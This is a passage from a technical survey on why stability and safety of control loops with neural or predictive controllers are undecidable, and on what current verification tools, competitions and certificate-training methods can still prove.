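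Local analysis cannot settle whether these systems are globally stable. Close to the origin nothing is clipped, so the system is just $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ determine whether it is locally stable. Blondel and colleagues prove that global asymptotic stability remains undecidable even when some power of $A$ is zero. Every rollout that starts close enough to the origin then reaches it exactly, in at most as many steps as there are variables, so an engineer who tested only that region would find no fault.

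Long simulations do not settle whether a system is stable in general either. For infinitely many $n$, there is a system with $n$ variables in which every rollout eventually reaches the origin, but at least one is still not there after $2^n$ steps. The same holds with any other computable function of $n$ in place of $2^n$.

A procedure can still confirm every saturated linear system that is stable. It first checks that all eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude below 1. It then computes the image of the whole cube $[-1,1]^n$ after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when the image lies strictly inside the cube. From then on nothing is clipped, so the linear rule takes every state to the origin. If the system is unstable but passes the eigenvalue check, the procedure runs forever.

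The reverse is true of safety, because simulation exposes every unsafe loop with a single known start, but no method confirms every safe one. Blondel and colleagues show that some unstable saturated systems have no cycle except rest at the origin, so searching for repeating cycles would not detect every unstable system.

### From clipping to ReLU controllers

A clipped unit is the difference of two ReLU units, apart from a constant:

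$$\mathrm{sat}(v) = \max(0, v+1) - \max(0, v-1) - 1.$$

For $v = 5$ this gives $6 - 4 - 1 = 1$, and for $v = -3$ it gives $0 - 0 - 1 = -1$. Korda (2021) uses this identity in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* to extend the result to learned controllers. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of $2n$ units computes $\mathrm{sat}(Ax)$, and the plant copies the network's output. So no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every linear plant with a ReLU controller. This also means that no one can compute in advance how large a stability certificate may have to be.

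In this construction, the number of state variables grows with the size of the encoded machine. If the network can be deeper, three state variables are enough, because ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise-affine map.

### Model predictive control

Undecidability also arises in control methods that involve no learning, such as model predictive control, which is standard in the process industries. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the next $N$ states, where $N$ is the horizon. It chooses the inputs that minimise a cost, subject to limits on the states and inputs. It then applies the first input and solves the problem again from the new state. In the linear version, the model is linear and the cost is quadratic.

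Linear model predictive control was already known to produce a continuous piecewise-affine closed loop, and stability was known to be undecidable for such loops in general. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, points out that these two facts do not prove that stability is undecidable for linear predictive control. Its closed loops are only some of the piecewise-affine loops, and a problem that is undecidable for a class can be decidable for a smaller class within it. For example, stability is decidable for saturated linear systems with symmetric $A$. The proof therefore has to start from a system in a class where stability is undecidable and find a predictive controller whose closed loop is exactly that system.

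Löfberg's simplest construction takes the saturated system $x_{k+1} = \mathrm{sat}(Ax_k)$ and defines the plant

$$x_{k+1} = 2Ax_k + u_k.$$

The horizon is one step. The controller minimises $\|x_k\|^2 + \|u_k\|^2 + \|x_{k+1}\|^2$, and the only constraint is that every entry of the next state must lie between $-1$ and $1$. Write $z$ for the next state and $y$ for $Ax_k$, so that $u_k = z - 2y$. The choice affects only the last two terms of the cost, and completing the square turns their sum into

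$$\|z - 2y\|^2 + \|z\|^2 = 2\|z - y\|^2 + 2\|y\|^2.$$

The controller cannot change $y$, so the best $z$ is the point of the box closest to $y$, which is $\mathrm{sat}(Ax_k)$. For example, with one variable, $A = 0.5$ and $x_k = 3$, the next state is $3 + u_k$. Without the limit, the controller would choose $u_k = -1.5$ and move to $1.5$. With the limit, it chooses $u_k = -2$ and moves to $\mathrm{sat}(1.5) = 1$.

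An algorithm that decided stability for linear predictive control would therefore also decide it for saturated linear systems. The optimisation problem in this construction has exactly one solution from every state, so undecidability does not come from long horizons or from states where the controller has no permitted move. Löfberg gives similar constructions in which only the inputs are limited, or in which the controller may exceed the input limits with a penalty.

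Another construction fixes the plant at three state variables and six inputs. It reduces from the stability problem for continuous piecewise-affine maps $\varphi$ in three variables. Each coordinate of $\varphi$ is a difference $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are maxima of finitely many affine functions. The plant's next state is $v - w$, where $v$ and $w$ each contain three of the inputs. The constraints require $v_i \ge p_i(x)$ and $w_i \ge q_i(x)$. The construction makes $p_i$ and $q_i$ large enough that the optimal choice sets every input to its lower limit. The next state is then $p(x) - q(x) = \varphi(x)$. The encoded machine affects only the number of inequalities and their coefficients.

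Engineers often avoid the problem by designing for stability from the start. They add a constraint and a cost on the last predicted state, which together guarantee that a Lyapunov function decreases. Löfberg's theorem rules out a general test for controllers that lack this kind of structure, as networks trained only for reward usually do, but it does not invalidate the guarantee for designs that have it.

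### Arnold's question

The results so far concern systems that move in steps. For continuous time, Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether an algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium of a polynomial vector field is stable. Such a field $F$ gives the rate of change of each state variable as a polynomial in the state, $\dot{Y} = F(Y)$. Arnold fixed the degree of the polynomials and allowed rational coefficients.

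The linear terms often determine whether an equilibrium is stable. It is stable if all eigenvalues of the linear part have negative real parts, and unstable if any has a positive real part. Otherwise, stability depends on the higher-order terms. For example, $\dot{x} = -x^3$ is stable at 0 and $\dot{x} = x^3$ is not, although both have linear part zero. Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can decide stability once the degree and dimension are high enough, perhaps already in dimension 3 with degree 3 or even 2.

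Korda (2026) proved the conjecture in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. The theorem concerns Lyapunov stability, which does not require convergence, and it holds even for homogeneous fields, in which every term has the same degree. For a certain fixed dimension and fixed odd degree, no algorithm can decide from the coefficients whether the origin is Lyapunov stable. The lowest dimension in which Korda proved this is 5.

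The reduction is from the halting problem for one fixed counter machine, whose input number varies. It uses the fact that scaling a trajectory of a homogeneous field gives another trajectory, at a different speed. The origin is therefore stable exactly when a single constant $C$ satisfies $|Y(t)| \le C|Y(0)|$ for all trajectories at all times.

Korda separates the state into its direction and its distance from the origin. As in the proof for counter machines, the direction runs the machine with a growing budget and restarts it whenever the budget runs out. In a correctly started run, each restart multiplies the distance from the origin by about $e^2$, or 7.4.

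If the machine halts after $T$ steps, any trajectory has at most about $T$ restarts that add to the distance, so one constant bounds all growth and the origin is stable. If the machine never halts, some trajectory restarts forever and its distance grows without limit. Scaled-down copies of that trajectory start arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is unstable. The proof counts restarts instead of steps because a state with no valid encoding may hold an enormous budget and run for a very long time. Such a run does not add to the distance, which grows only at restarts, and a restart replaces whatever was encoded with the correct input.

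Korda obtained the results with ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and disclaims any intellectual credit for them. AI systems also wrote a proof of the main theorem, and the proof checker Lean verifies that proof.

Most controllers need more than Lyapunov stability, which allows the system to circle the target forever. Korda also proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for polynomial fields that are not homogeneous. In *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) show that there is a number $N$ such that the problem is undecidable for homogeneous fields in every dimension from $N$ upwards and for every odd degree from 3 upwards. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated their original results in July 2026, before Korda's paper appeared, and the main theorem also has a Lean proof.

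Shevchenko and colleagues also start from the halting problem but take a different route. A classical theorem translates each halting question into whether certain polynomial equations have a whole-number solution. They construct a sum of waves to which each solution contributes a positive long-run average and nothing else contributes, so the average is nonzero exactly when the program halts. A polynomial system can generate this sum as it runs and accumulate its value. They build the final field so that a nonzero average draws every trajectory to the origin, while a zero average leaves some that do not converge.

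This gives a field of some high odd degree, and adding variables then lowers the degree to 3. For example, if the field has degree 5 in $x_1$ and $x_2$, the new variables are the products $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. The velocity of each product has degree 6 in the old variables, so it has degree 3 in the new ones. Most values of the new variables do not come from any $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the construction adds a term that pulls such states towards values that do, or towards the origin. The same step, applied to Korda's result, shows that Lyapunov stability is undecidable for cubic fields in high dimensions.

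For homogeneous fields, local and global asymptotic stability are the same property, because the trajectories look alike at every scale. Shevchenko and colleagues use this to show that local asymptotic stability is also undecidable in high dimensions for general polynomial fields of any degree 3 or higher. Considering only starting points near the target therefore makes stability decidable for saturated linear systems, but not for polynomial fields in general.

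### The difference between hard and undecidable

Before these results, the main known obstacle for polynomial fields was computing time. Ahmadi and Parrilo, whom Korda cites, showed that deciding local or global asymptotic stability of cubic fields is strongly NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if the numbers in the input are small.

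An NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm that always gives the right answer, though it may take a very long time. Ahmadi had asked whether such an algorithm exists for homogeneous cubic fields, and Shevchenko and colleagues proved that none does. The earlier hardness result also uses more variables to encode larger problems, so little follows from it about systems of a given size. The new results hold at a fixed dimension and degree, where only the coefficients change.

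Even when stability is undecidable, a procedure may be able to confirm it in the cases where it holds. For homogeneous fields, Shevchenko and colleagues describe a procedure that confirms global asymptotic stability whenever it holds. It relies on a theorem of Ahmadi and El Khadir that every homogeneous field with this property has a Lyapunov function of a particular algebraic form. An algorithm can decide whether a suitable function of a given degree exists, so the procedure tries each degree in turn. If the field is not asymptotically stable, the search never ends. No such procedure is known for Lyapunov stability.

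### Cases that are decidable or still open

Stability can be easy to decide when the system has few variables or a simple enough form. A continuous map $f$ of one variable with $f(0) = 0$ is globally asymptotically stable exactly when $f(x) < x$ and $f(f(x)) < x$ for every $x > 0$, and the reverse inequalities hold for every $x < 0$. If $f$ is piecewise affine with rational coefficients, an algorithm can check these inequalities. The loop with the overly strong actuator, $f(x) = -1.5x$, fails because $f(f(x)) = 2.25x$, which is greater than $x$ when $x > 0$.

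The origin is never asymptotically stable for a homogeneous field of even degree. For example, solutions of $\dot{x} = x^2$ move towards 0 from the left but away from it on the right. In general, the velocity at $-x$ equals the velocity at $x$, so every trajectory that approaches the origin has a mirror image that leaves it.

The table lists the boundaries that these works establish. Except in the row on Lyapunov stability, the property is global asymptotic stability.

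| Class | Undecidable | Decidable | Left open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-affine maps with jumps | 2 variables | | 1 variable | Blondel and colleagues |
| Continuous piecewise-affine maps | 3 variables | 1 variable | 2 variables | Blondel and colleagues |
| Saturated linear systems | any number of variables allowed | symmetric $A$ | | Blondel and colleagues |
| Linear predictive control | horizon 1, with 3 states and 6 inputs | no constraints | few states and a single input | Löfberg |
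| Homogeneous fields, Lyapunov stability | dimension 5 at some odd degree; every odd degree from 3 in high dimensions | dimensions 1 and 2; degree 1 | dimensions 3 and 4; degree 2 | Korda; Shevchenko and colleagues |
| Homogeneous fields | every odd degree from 3 in high dimensions | dimensions 1 and 2; degree 1; even degrees | dimension 3 with degree 3 | Shevchenko and colleagues |

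## Where verification is still possible

The undecidability proofs use exact arithmetic and loops that run forever. Real controllers round every number, often to 32 bits, and every flight or drive ends. The theorems do not apply to some real loops, because a limit on the number of steps, the precision or the plant makes safety decidable. Other limits that sound just as realistic do not make it decidable.

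### A fixed number of steps

Safety over a fixed number of steps is decidable if the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is piecewise linear. If the plant is also continuous, a ReLU network can compute it, so a single ReLU network can compute $k$ steps of the controller and plant together. This network is roughly $k$ times as deep as the one for a single step. Deciding whether any allowed starting state leads to an unsafe state is then an NP-complete problem about that network's inputs and outputs.

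The difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ regions, and up to $2^{nk}$ after $k$ trips, but trained networks have far fewer. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the regions of an aerospace control network with 8 inputs and two layers of 256 units. The bound for 512 units is about $10^{154}$, but the network had 6.4 million regions, and listing them took 16 minutes. A network with two layers of 64 units for a lunar-landing game had only 734.

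The digit-reading automata of Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to plants that switch between several linear rules. Such an automaton reads the binary digits of the old and new states side by side and accepts if the new state is the correct successor. A finite automaton can check addition or multiplication by a fixed fraction because it only has to track a carry, but it cannot check the product of two state variables. The method therefore doesn't cover a car whose motion depends on speed times the cosine of its heading.

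For each $k$, chaining $k$ copies of this automaton gives one that describes $k$ trips. An algorithm can check whether the chained automaton accepts any pair of an allowed start and an unsafe end, so safety up to step $k$ is decidable. Without a limit on $k$, trying each $k$ in turn eventually detects every unsafe loop but cannot confirm every safe one.

### A time limit

A time limit does not always limit the number of steps. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds takes 50 steps in 5 seconds, but a hybrid automaton may jump between modes any number of times in the same 5 seconds.

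*Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) studies rectangular automata, in which every condition compares one variable with constants and every rate lies in a fixed interval. If no rate is negative, an algorithm can decide whether the automaton reaches a given mode within $T$ time units. The proof shortens any run of duration at most $T$ to one that ends in the same state and has at most exponentially many jumps, so the algorithm needs to check only finitely many sequences of jumps. The problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so the algorithm is practical only for small models.

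The stopwatch automata that simulate counter machines belong to this class, since their rates are 0 and 1. In that simulation, each subtraction takes three rounds of 4 time units, so a limit of 1,200 units allows at most 100 subtractions.

The time-bounded problem is also undecidable if rates can be negative or conditions can compare two variables, because such an automaton can fit a computation of any length into a fixed time. So safety can be undecidable even when every mission ends.

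### Resetting variables at each switch

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues also found that reachability is decidable with no time limit for a class of hybrid automata called initialized rectangular automata. A rectangular automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's rate also gives that variable a new value from a fixed interval. A stopwatch breaks this rule because it keeps its value when it pauses, and the simulation of a counter machine depends on that value.

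The proof turns an initialized automaton into a timed automaton, for which reachability is decidable. If a variable's rate can be anything between 1 and 3, one variable with rate 1 tracks its lowest possible value and another with rate 3 tracks its highest. Rescaling then turns every variable into a clock with rate 1.

The rule does not hold for most physical quantities. When a car brakes, its position starts to change at a different rate, but the car does not jump to a new place. An initialized model must reset the position to a value from some interval at that moment, so it no longer records where the car was.

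### Finite precision

If both the controller and the plant run in 32-bit arithmetic, the closed loop has finitely many states. Simulating it from each allowed starting state until a state repeats therefore determines whether it is safe.

This works well for the counter program with the flipped sign, whose counter grows by 1 every three trips. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a computer evaluates the simplified formulas for that loop in this arithmetic, the counter stops growing there and the state repeats, so a simulation of about 50 million trips proves that the loop never reaches the stop line.

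Usually there are too many states to check them all. Three 32-bit variables have $2^{96}$ combinations, about $8 \times 10^{28}$, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need 2.5 trillion years. The 39 inputs of the satellite controller have more than $10^{375}$ combinations.

Rounding in the controller also does not make the plant finite. The satellite's orientation varies continuously, even though its computer stores a rounded value. A simulator that rounds the plant's state is finite, but a proof about it applies only to that simulator, with its particular rounding.

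### Sigmoid networks

Many controllers use the sigmoid $\sigma(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$ instead of ReLU, and the exponential makes even a single pass harder to analyse. An algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers such as "for all". No one yet knows whether this is still true when the statements can also use exponentials.

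*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) uses a substitution to remove the exponentials from networks with one hidden layer. For example, a unit with weight 2 and no bias computes $1/(1 + e^{-2y})$. Substituting $z = e^{-y}$ turns this into $1/(1 + z^2)$. If $y$ lies between 0 and $\ln 2$, then $z$ lies between $1/2$ and 1.

The method requires these new limits to be rational. The interval from 0 to 1 fails this requirement because $1/e$ is irrational, but widening it to end at $\ln 2.72$, about 1.0006, fixes the problem. The biases have to satisfy a similar condition, which any nonzero fraction fails. Each such bias would first have to be replaced with a nearby value that is the logarithm of a fraction, so the result would apply to a slightly different network.

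With a second hidden layer, sigmoids appear inside the exponents and the substitution no longer works. Ivanov and colleagues show that the single-pass question is still decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture is, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations except those that follow from the laws of exponents. The conjecture matters because computing more digits of an expression can never prove that it is exactly zero, only that it is not. The conditional result also covers a fixed number of steps with a polynomial plant, because those too can be written as one formula with exponentials, but it does not cover unlimited time.

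The Verisig tool itself does not depend on the conjecture. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so the tool can rewrite a network with $L$ layers of $N$ units as a hybrid system with $L + 1$ modes and $2N$ variables. Existing programs for hybrid systems then bound the combined behaviour of the network and the plant. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to verify a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that steers a quadrotor past obstacles.

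### Answers up to a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke avoid the problem of exact zeros by asking for less. In their scheme, the user chooses a tolerance $\delta > 0$, and the algorithm returns one of two answers:

- no state satisfies the condition, or
- some state satisfies it after every inequality is relaxed by $\delta$.

If both answers are true, the algorithm may return either one, so it never has to settle a borderline case. This version of the problem is decidable for conditions with sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations, as long as every variable stays within a bounded interval. Ivanov and colleagues point out that this result covers sigmoid networks of any depth.

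For example, suppose the halving loop starts anywhere between 0 and 2, and the question is whether the next state can exceed 1. It cannot, because the largest possible value is exactly 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, the relaxed question is whether the next state can exceed 0.99, and it can. Both answers are therefore correct. If states above 1 are unsafe, the first answer proves this step safe. The second means only that the loop is unsafe or comes within 0.01 of being unsafe, and a smaller $\delta$ may or may not settle which.

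Time and the number of steps must also be bounded, so a tolerance does not make safety over unlimited time decidable. A tolerance also complicates stability proofs. The decrease of a Lyapunov function shrinks to zero at the target state, so any tolerance exceeds it close enough to the target. Tools therefore leave out a small region around the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet and $10^{-4}$ for FOSSIL, both of which use the tolerance-based solver dReal, and $10^{-6}$ for their own tool, Hyperlyve. Such a check can show that rollouts come close to the target, but proving that they converge to it requires a separate argument, for instance from the eigenvalues of the linearised loop.

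### Does noise make safety decidable?

The machines in the undecidability proofs seem easily disrupted by noise. If a machine stores its memory as a base-4 fraction, noise of 0.001 leaves only about the first five digits reliable. In 1999 Martin Fränzle conjectured that undecidability arises only because the models distinguish real numbers with infinite precision.

A year later, Henzinger and Raskin's *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* refuted the conjecture for one natural definition of noise. The definition uses tubes. A tube around a run contains all runs with the same events in the same order whose timing differs by less than some $\varepsilon > 0$. A mode is robustly reachable only if a whole tube of runs leads to it, so a mode that the automaton can enter only at exactly time 1 does not count. Robust reachability is still undecidable for rectangular automata. Ordinary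 reachability also stays undecidable when every condition uses an open interval, so none requires an exact value.

This is because $\varepsilon$ may depend on the run. A computation that halts has finitely many steps, so it can tolerate some error, even if a longer computation tolerates less. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish this from fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance, as a computer with 32-bit numbers does. Fixing $\varepsilon$ makes many of these problems decidable.

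Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) showed that reachability is decidable for robust systems, whose reachable states do not change under small enough noise. These can include piecewise-affine maps. One procedure searches for a violation and stops if the loop is unsafe. A second adds noise of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, checks each noisy version on a finite grid, and stops if the loop stays safe under some small amount of noise. If the loop is safe only without noise, both procedures run forever.

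The two results are compatible because Asarin and Bouajjani's procedure does not have to return an answer for every system. No algorithm can determine in advance which systems are robust, either. Noise can only add reachable states, so a loop whose answer changes under arbitrarily small noise must be safe without it. An algorithm that recognised such loops could declare them safe and leave the rest to the two procedures. Together, they would decide safety for all loops, which is impossible.

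Few engineers would want a controller that is safe only when there is no noise at all. For controllers that stay safe under a little noise, the main obstacle to verification is running time, which can be enormous because no computable limit on it holds for all robust loops.

### How a sound verifier works

Most tools enclose the reachable states in boxes or similar sets, as Kresse and colleagues do, rather than trying to decide the question. The halving loop is again an example, with plant $x + u$, controller $u = -0.5x$, allowed starts $|x| \le 2$ and unsafe states $|x| \ge 3$.

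Suppose the verifier stores only an interval for each quantity.

1. It passes $[-2, 2]$ through the controller and finds that $u$ lies in $[-1, 1]$.
2. It adds the two intervals and finds that the next state lies in $[-3, 3]$.

The true next states fill only $[-1, 1]$. The interval is three times as wide because it allows for $x = 2$ together with $u = 1$, although the controller outputs $-1$ at $x = 2$. The interval touches the unsafe states, so the verifier cannot confirm that the loop is safe. Over the next two steps, the interval grows to $[-4.5, 4.5]$ and then $[-6.75, 6.75]$, while the true set shrinks to $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and then $[-0.25, 0.25]$.

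Splitting the starting interval helps. From $[0, 2]$, the action lies in $[-1, 0]$ and the next state in $[-1, 2]$. From $[-2, 0]$, the next state lies in $[-2, 1]$. Together these cover $[-2, 2]$, which is the set of allowed starts. One step from this set therefore always leads back into it, and by induction the loop is safe forever. Smaller pieces give tighter results:

| Pieces | Width of each | Enclosure after one step |
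|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $[-3, 3]$ |
| 2 | 2 | $[-2, 2]$ |
| 4 | 1 | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ |
| 8 | 0.5 | $[-1.25, 1.25]$ |

With more state variables, splitting soon becomes expensive. Halving a box along each of 12 axes produces 4,096 boxes.

Better tools also track how the quantities depend on each other. A verifier that tracks $u = -0.5x$ computes the next state as $0.5x$, with no error. For larger networks some error remains, because each ReLU unit has a bend at 0. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 2, a verifier may bound the output from above by the straight line $\tfrac{2}{3}(z + 1)$. At $z = 0$ this allows an output of 2/3, where the true output is 0. A smaller box contains fewer bends, so splitting reduces this error too.

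The shape of the set matters as well. A loop in the plane that rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.8 at each step makes every rollout converge to the origin. But it moves the corners of the square $[-1, 1]^2$ onto the axes at distance 1.13 from the origin, which is outside the square. No box with sides parallel to the axes maps into itself under this loop, however precise the arithmetic. A disc centred at the origin does, and so does a union of small boxes that approximates the disc closely enough.

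### What current tools can do

Two annual competitions measure the state of the art. One of them, VNN-COMP, tests tools that analyse a single pass through a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks 13 tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing.

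Rounding complicates the scoring. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only to within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses them by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

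ARCH-COMP is the corresponding event for closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most five hidden layers, 12 inputs and about a thousand units. All the requirements cover a limited time, from 1 to 40 seconds for most benchmarks. The table gives the time three of the tools took to prove a requirement.

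| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | avoid a set of states for 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | settle at a target height within 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | stay within limits for 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
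| Spacecraft docking | 4 | obey a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor shows how much the enclosure method matters. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to a hundredth of its width in each direction, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct.

No tool solved the docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed grows with the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft may already be moving at 98 per cent of the permitted speed. Even a small error in the enclosure therefore crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement in 7 seconds when the range of starting speeds was halved.

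Balancing a pole on a cart was nearly as hard. The controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. Only CORA proved this requirement. It took 227 seconds, and the proof covers only a starting set reduced to 40 per cent of its width in each direction.

The tools took seconds at most to find violations. For a model aeroplane and a second double-pendulum controller, they in each case simulated a run that violated the requirements, then computed rigorous bounds around that run to rule out rounding error as the cause.

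Some verdicts depend on details of the model. In a collision-avoidance benchmark, for one of the starting climb rates, the aircraft avoids the intruder if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot picks the worst one. A pendulum controller meets its requirement if it updates its action every 0.05 seconds, but fails in the fourth tool, immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously.

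Progress from year to year is slow. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the list of solved cases hardly changed. The largest gains were in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Checking a proof of stability

A Lyapunov function can give a guarantee over unlimited time, which the competition benchmarks do not cover. Hyperlyve checks Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks, for plants in continuous time. It lists the regions in which the function $V$ is affine. Within each region, $V$ is smallest at a corner, so testing the corners shows whether it is positive. The gradient of $V$ is also constant there, so the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition is the closed-loop dynamics. Hyperlyve bounds this part and splits any region where the bound is too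 loose.

Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to check a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, which treat the whole domain as one problem, did not finish within an hour. On models of an epidemic in a network of 7 to 10 communities, Hyperlyve took about 3 seconds, and the other two again ran out of time. The epidemic models have more variables than the arm but no controller. Including the search for a suitable $V$, verification took 53 minutes for the arm and 77 seconds for the epidemic with 10 communities.

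Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the check is sound and complete if it can split regions without limit. Completeness here means that the check eventually confirms any given $V$ that strictly decreases. It does not guarantee that anyone will find such a $V$ for every stable loop, or that a network of a given size can represent one, so the theorem does not contradict the undecidability of stability. The theorem also applies to the ideal algorithm, whereas the program works with rounded numbers and leaves out the small region around the target.

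They describe a successful check as proof of stability throughout the chosen box, but that is too strong. The conditions hold only inside the box, and a rollout may leave it. One of their test systems is

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2,$$

on the box where both variables lie between $-10$ and 10. From the start $(10, 5)$, the first variable rises to about 109 before it falls back towards 0. This system does converge from everywhere, but a check inside the box could not have shown that. What the check does establish is that rollouts approach the target if they start in a set $V \le c$ that lies entirely inside the box.

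### Designing a loop that can be verified

An engineer can choose a loop that comes with a proof instead of trying to verify an arbitrary one. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for AI systems in general, which is to build them from operations with proven properties and require that every system halts.

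Such a restriction always excludes something useful. Suppose every program in some language halts, and let $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ be a list of those that turn one whole number into another. A program that always halts can compute the function that maps $n$ to $P_n(n) + 1$. But this function differs from $P_1$ at 1, from $P_2$ at 2 and so on, so no program in the language computes it.

This loss matters little for a neural controller, because a single pass through the network always ends. The closed loop, however, may run forever. Making it halt means ending control after a set number of steps, which is acceptable for docking a spacecraft but not for a pacemaker.

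An engineer can also restrict the controller's actions. In the running example, with plant $x + u$, a final stage can clip $u$ to the range from $-2 - x$ to $2 - x$. The next state then always lies between $-2$ and 2, so the loop is safe with any network. The proof takes one line and does not depend on the network's weights.

This design rules out controllers that would briefly pass through 2.5 on their way to the target, although 2.5 is a safe state. The proof depends on the plant. If the actuator is five times as strong, a network output of $u = -4$ at $x = 2$ passes through the clipping stage unchanged, and the state jumps to $-18$. Clipping also does not make the loop converge.

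Training can make a controller easier to verify without restricting its form. One ARCH-COMP benchmark compares two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The first was trained on individual states, as is standard. The second was trained on small sets of states, with a reward for behaving similarly throughout each set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the first and 22 for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Sasaki and colleagues report this for one pair of networks on one task. They do not compare how quickly or smoothly the two controllers bring the robot to the goal, so the result does not show how much performance, if any, the second one gives up.

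## Training a certificate and checking it: why zero loss is not yet a proof

A trained controller does not come with a certificate, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as one. They turn the certificate's conditions into a loss, which they can evaluate at only finitely many states. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at those states, but a verifier still has to check all the others.

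### From conditions to a loss

The main condition on a Lyapunov function is that $V$ falls at every step. Let

$$h(x) = V(C(x)) - V(x),$$

which is negative wherever $V$ falls. The hinge loss at $x$ is

$$\max(0,\ h(x) + \varepsilon).$$

The hinge term at a state is zero if $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$, the training margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The sampled loss averages this term over a finite set of states. Gradient descent can lower the loss by adjusting the weights of the certificate, the controller or both. Any further condition, such as $B(x) \ge 0$ at the allowed starting states, adds its own hinge term.

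The bad guess from the halving loop, $V(x) = x^2/(1 + x^4)$, has zero loss with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and samples at 0.5 and 1, because $V$ falls by 0.17 and 0.26 at these states. At $x = 2$, however, $V$ rises by 0.26. Adding this state to the samples makes the loss positive, and training then has to change $V$.

### The counterexample-guided loop

Most methods find such states with a verifier and feed them back into training:

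```
1  Choose a finite set D of sampled states.
2  Train the certificate V and the controller N until the loss
   on D is zero or a step limit is reached.
3  Run the verifier on the whole domain.
4  If it proves every condition, return V and N.
5  If time has run out, return "no result".
6  Add its counterexamples, and some states near them, to D.
   Go to step 2.
```

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, used this loop for systems with no separate controller. They point out that the training step can be arbitrarily crude, because only the verifier's answer counts as proof. The loop is therefore sound if the verifier is, but it is not complete, because it may run forever even when a certificate exists.

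They also found two ways in which training lowers the loss without getting closer to a valid certificate. In one, the hinge term is zero past its threshold, so training tends to stop with values that barely satisfy the conditions at the samples. A verifier easily refutes such candidates. To counter this, they added a small, capped reward for exceeding the threshold.

The other problem concerns conditions that apply only to some states. In continuous time, a barrier function must not decrease where $B(x) = 0$. Samples almost never land exactly on that surface, so the loss covers a belt of states where $B$ is close to 0. Training often produced a function with no samples in the belt, which made that part of the loss zero without testing the condition. Widening the belt did not prevent this. The remedy was to reward samples that lie in the belt and satisfy the condition, instead of penalising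 those that violate it.

### A spacecraft docking controller

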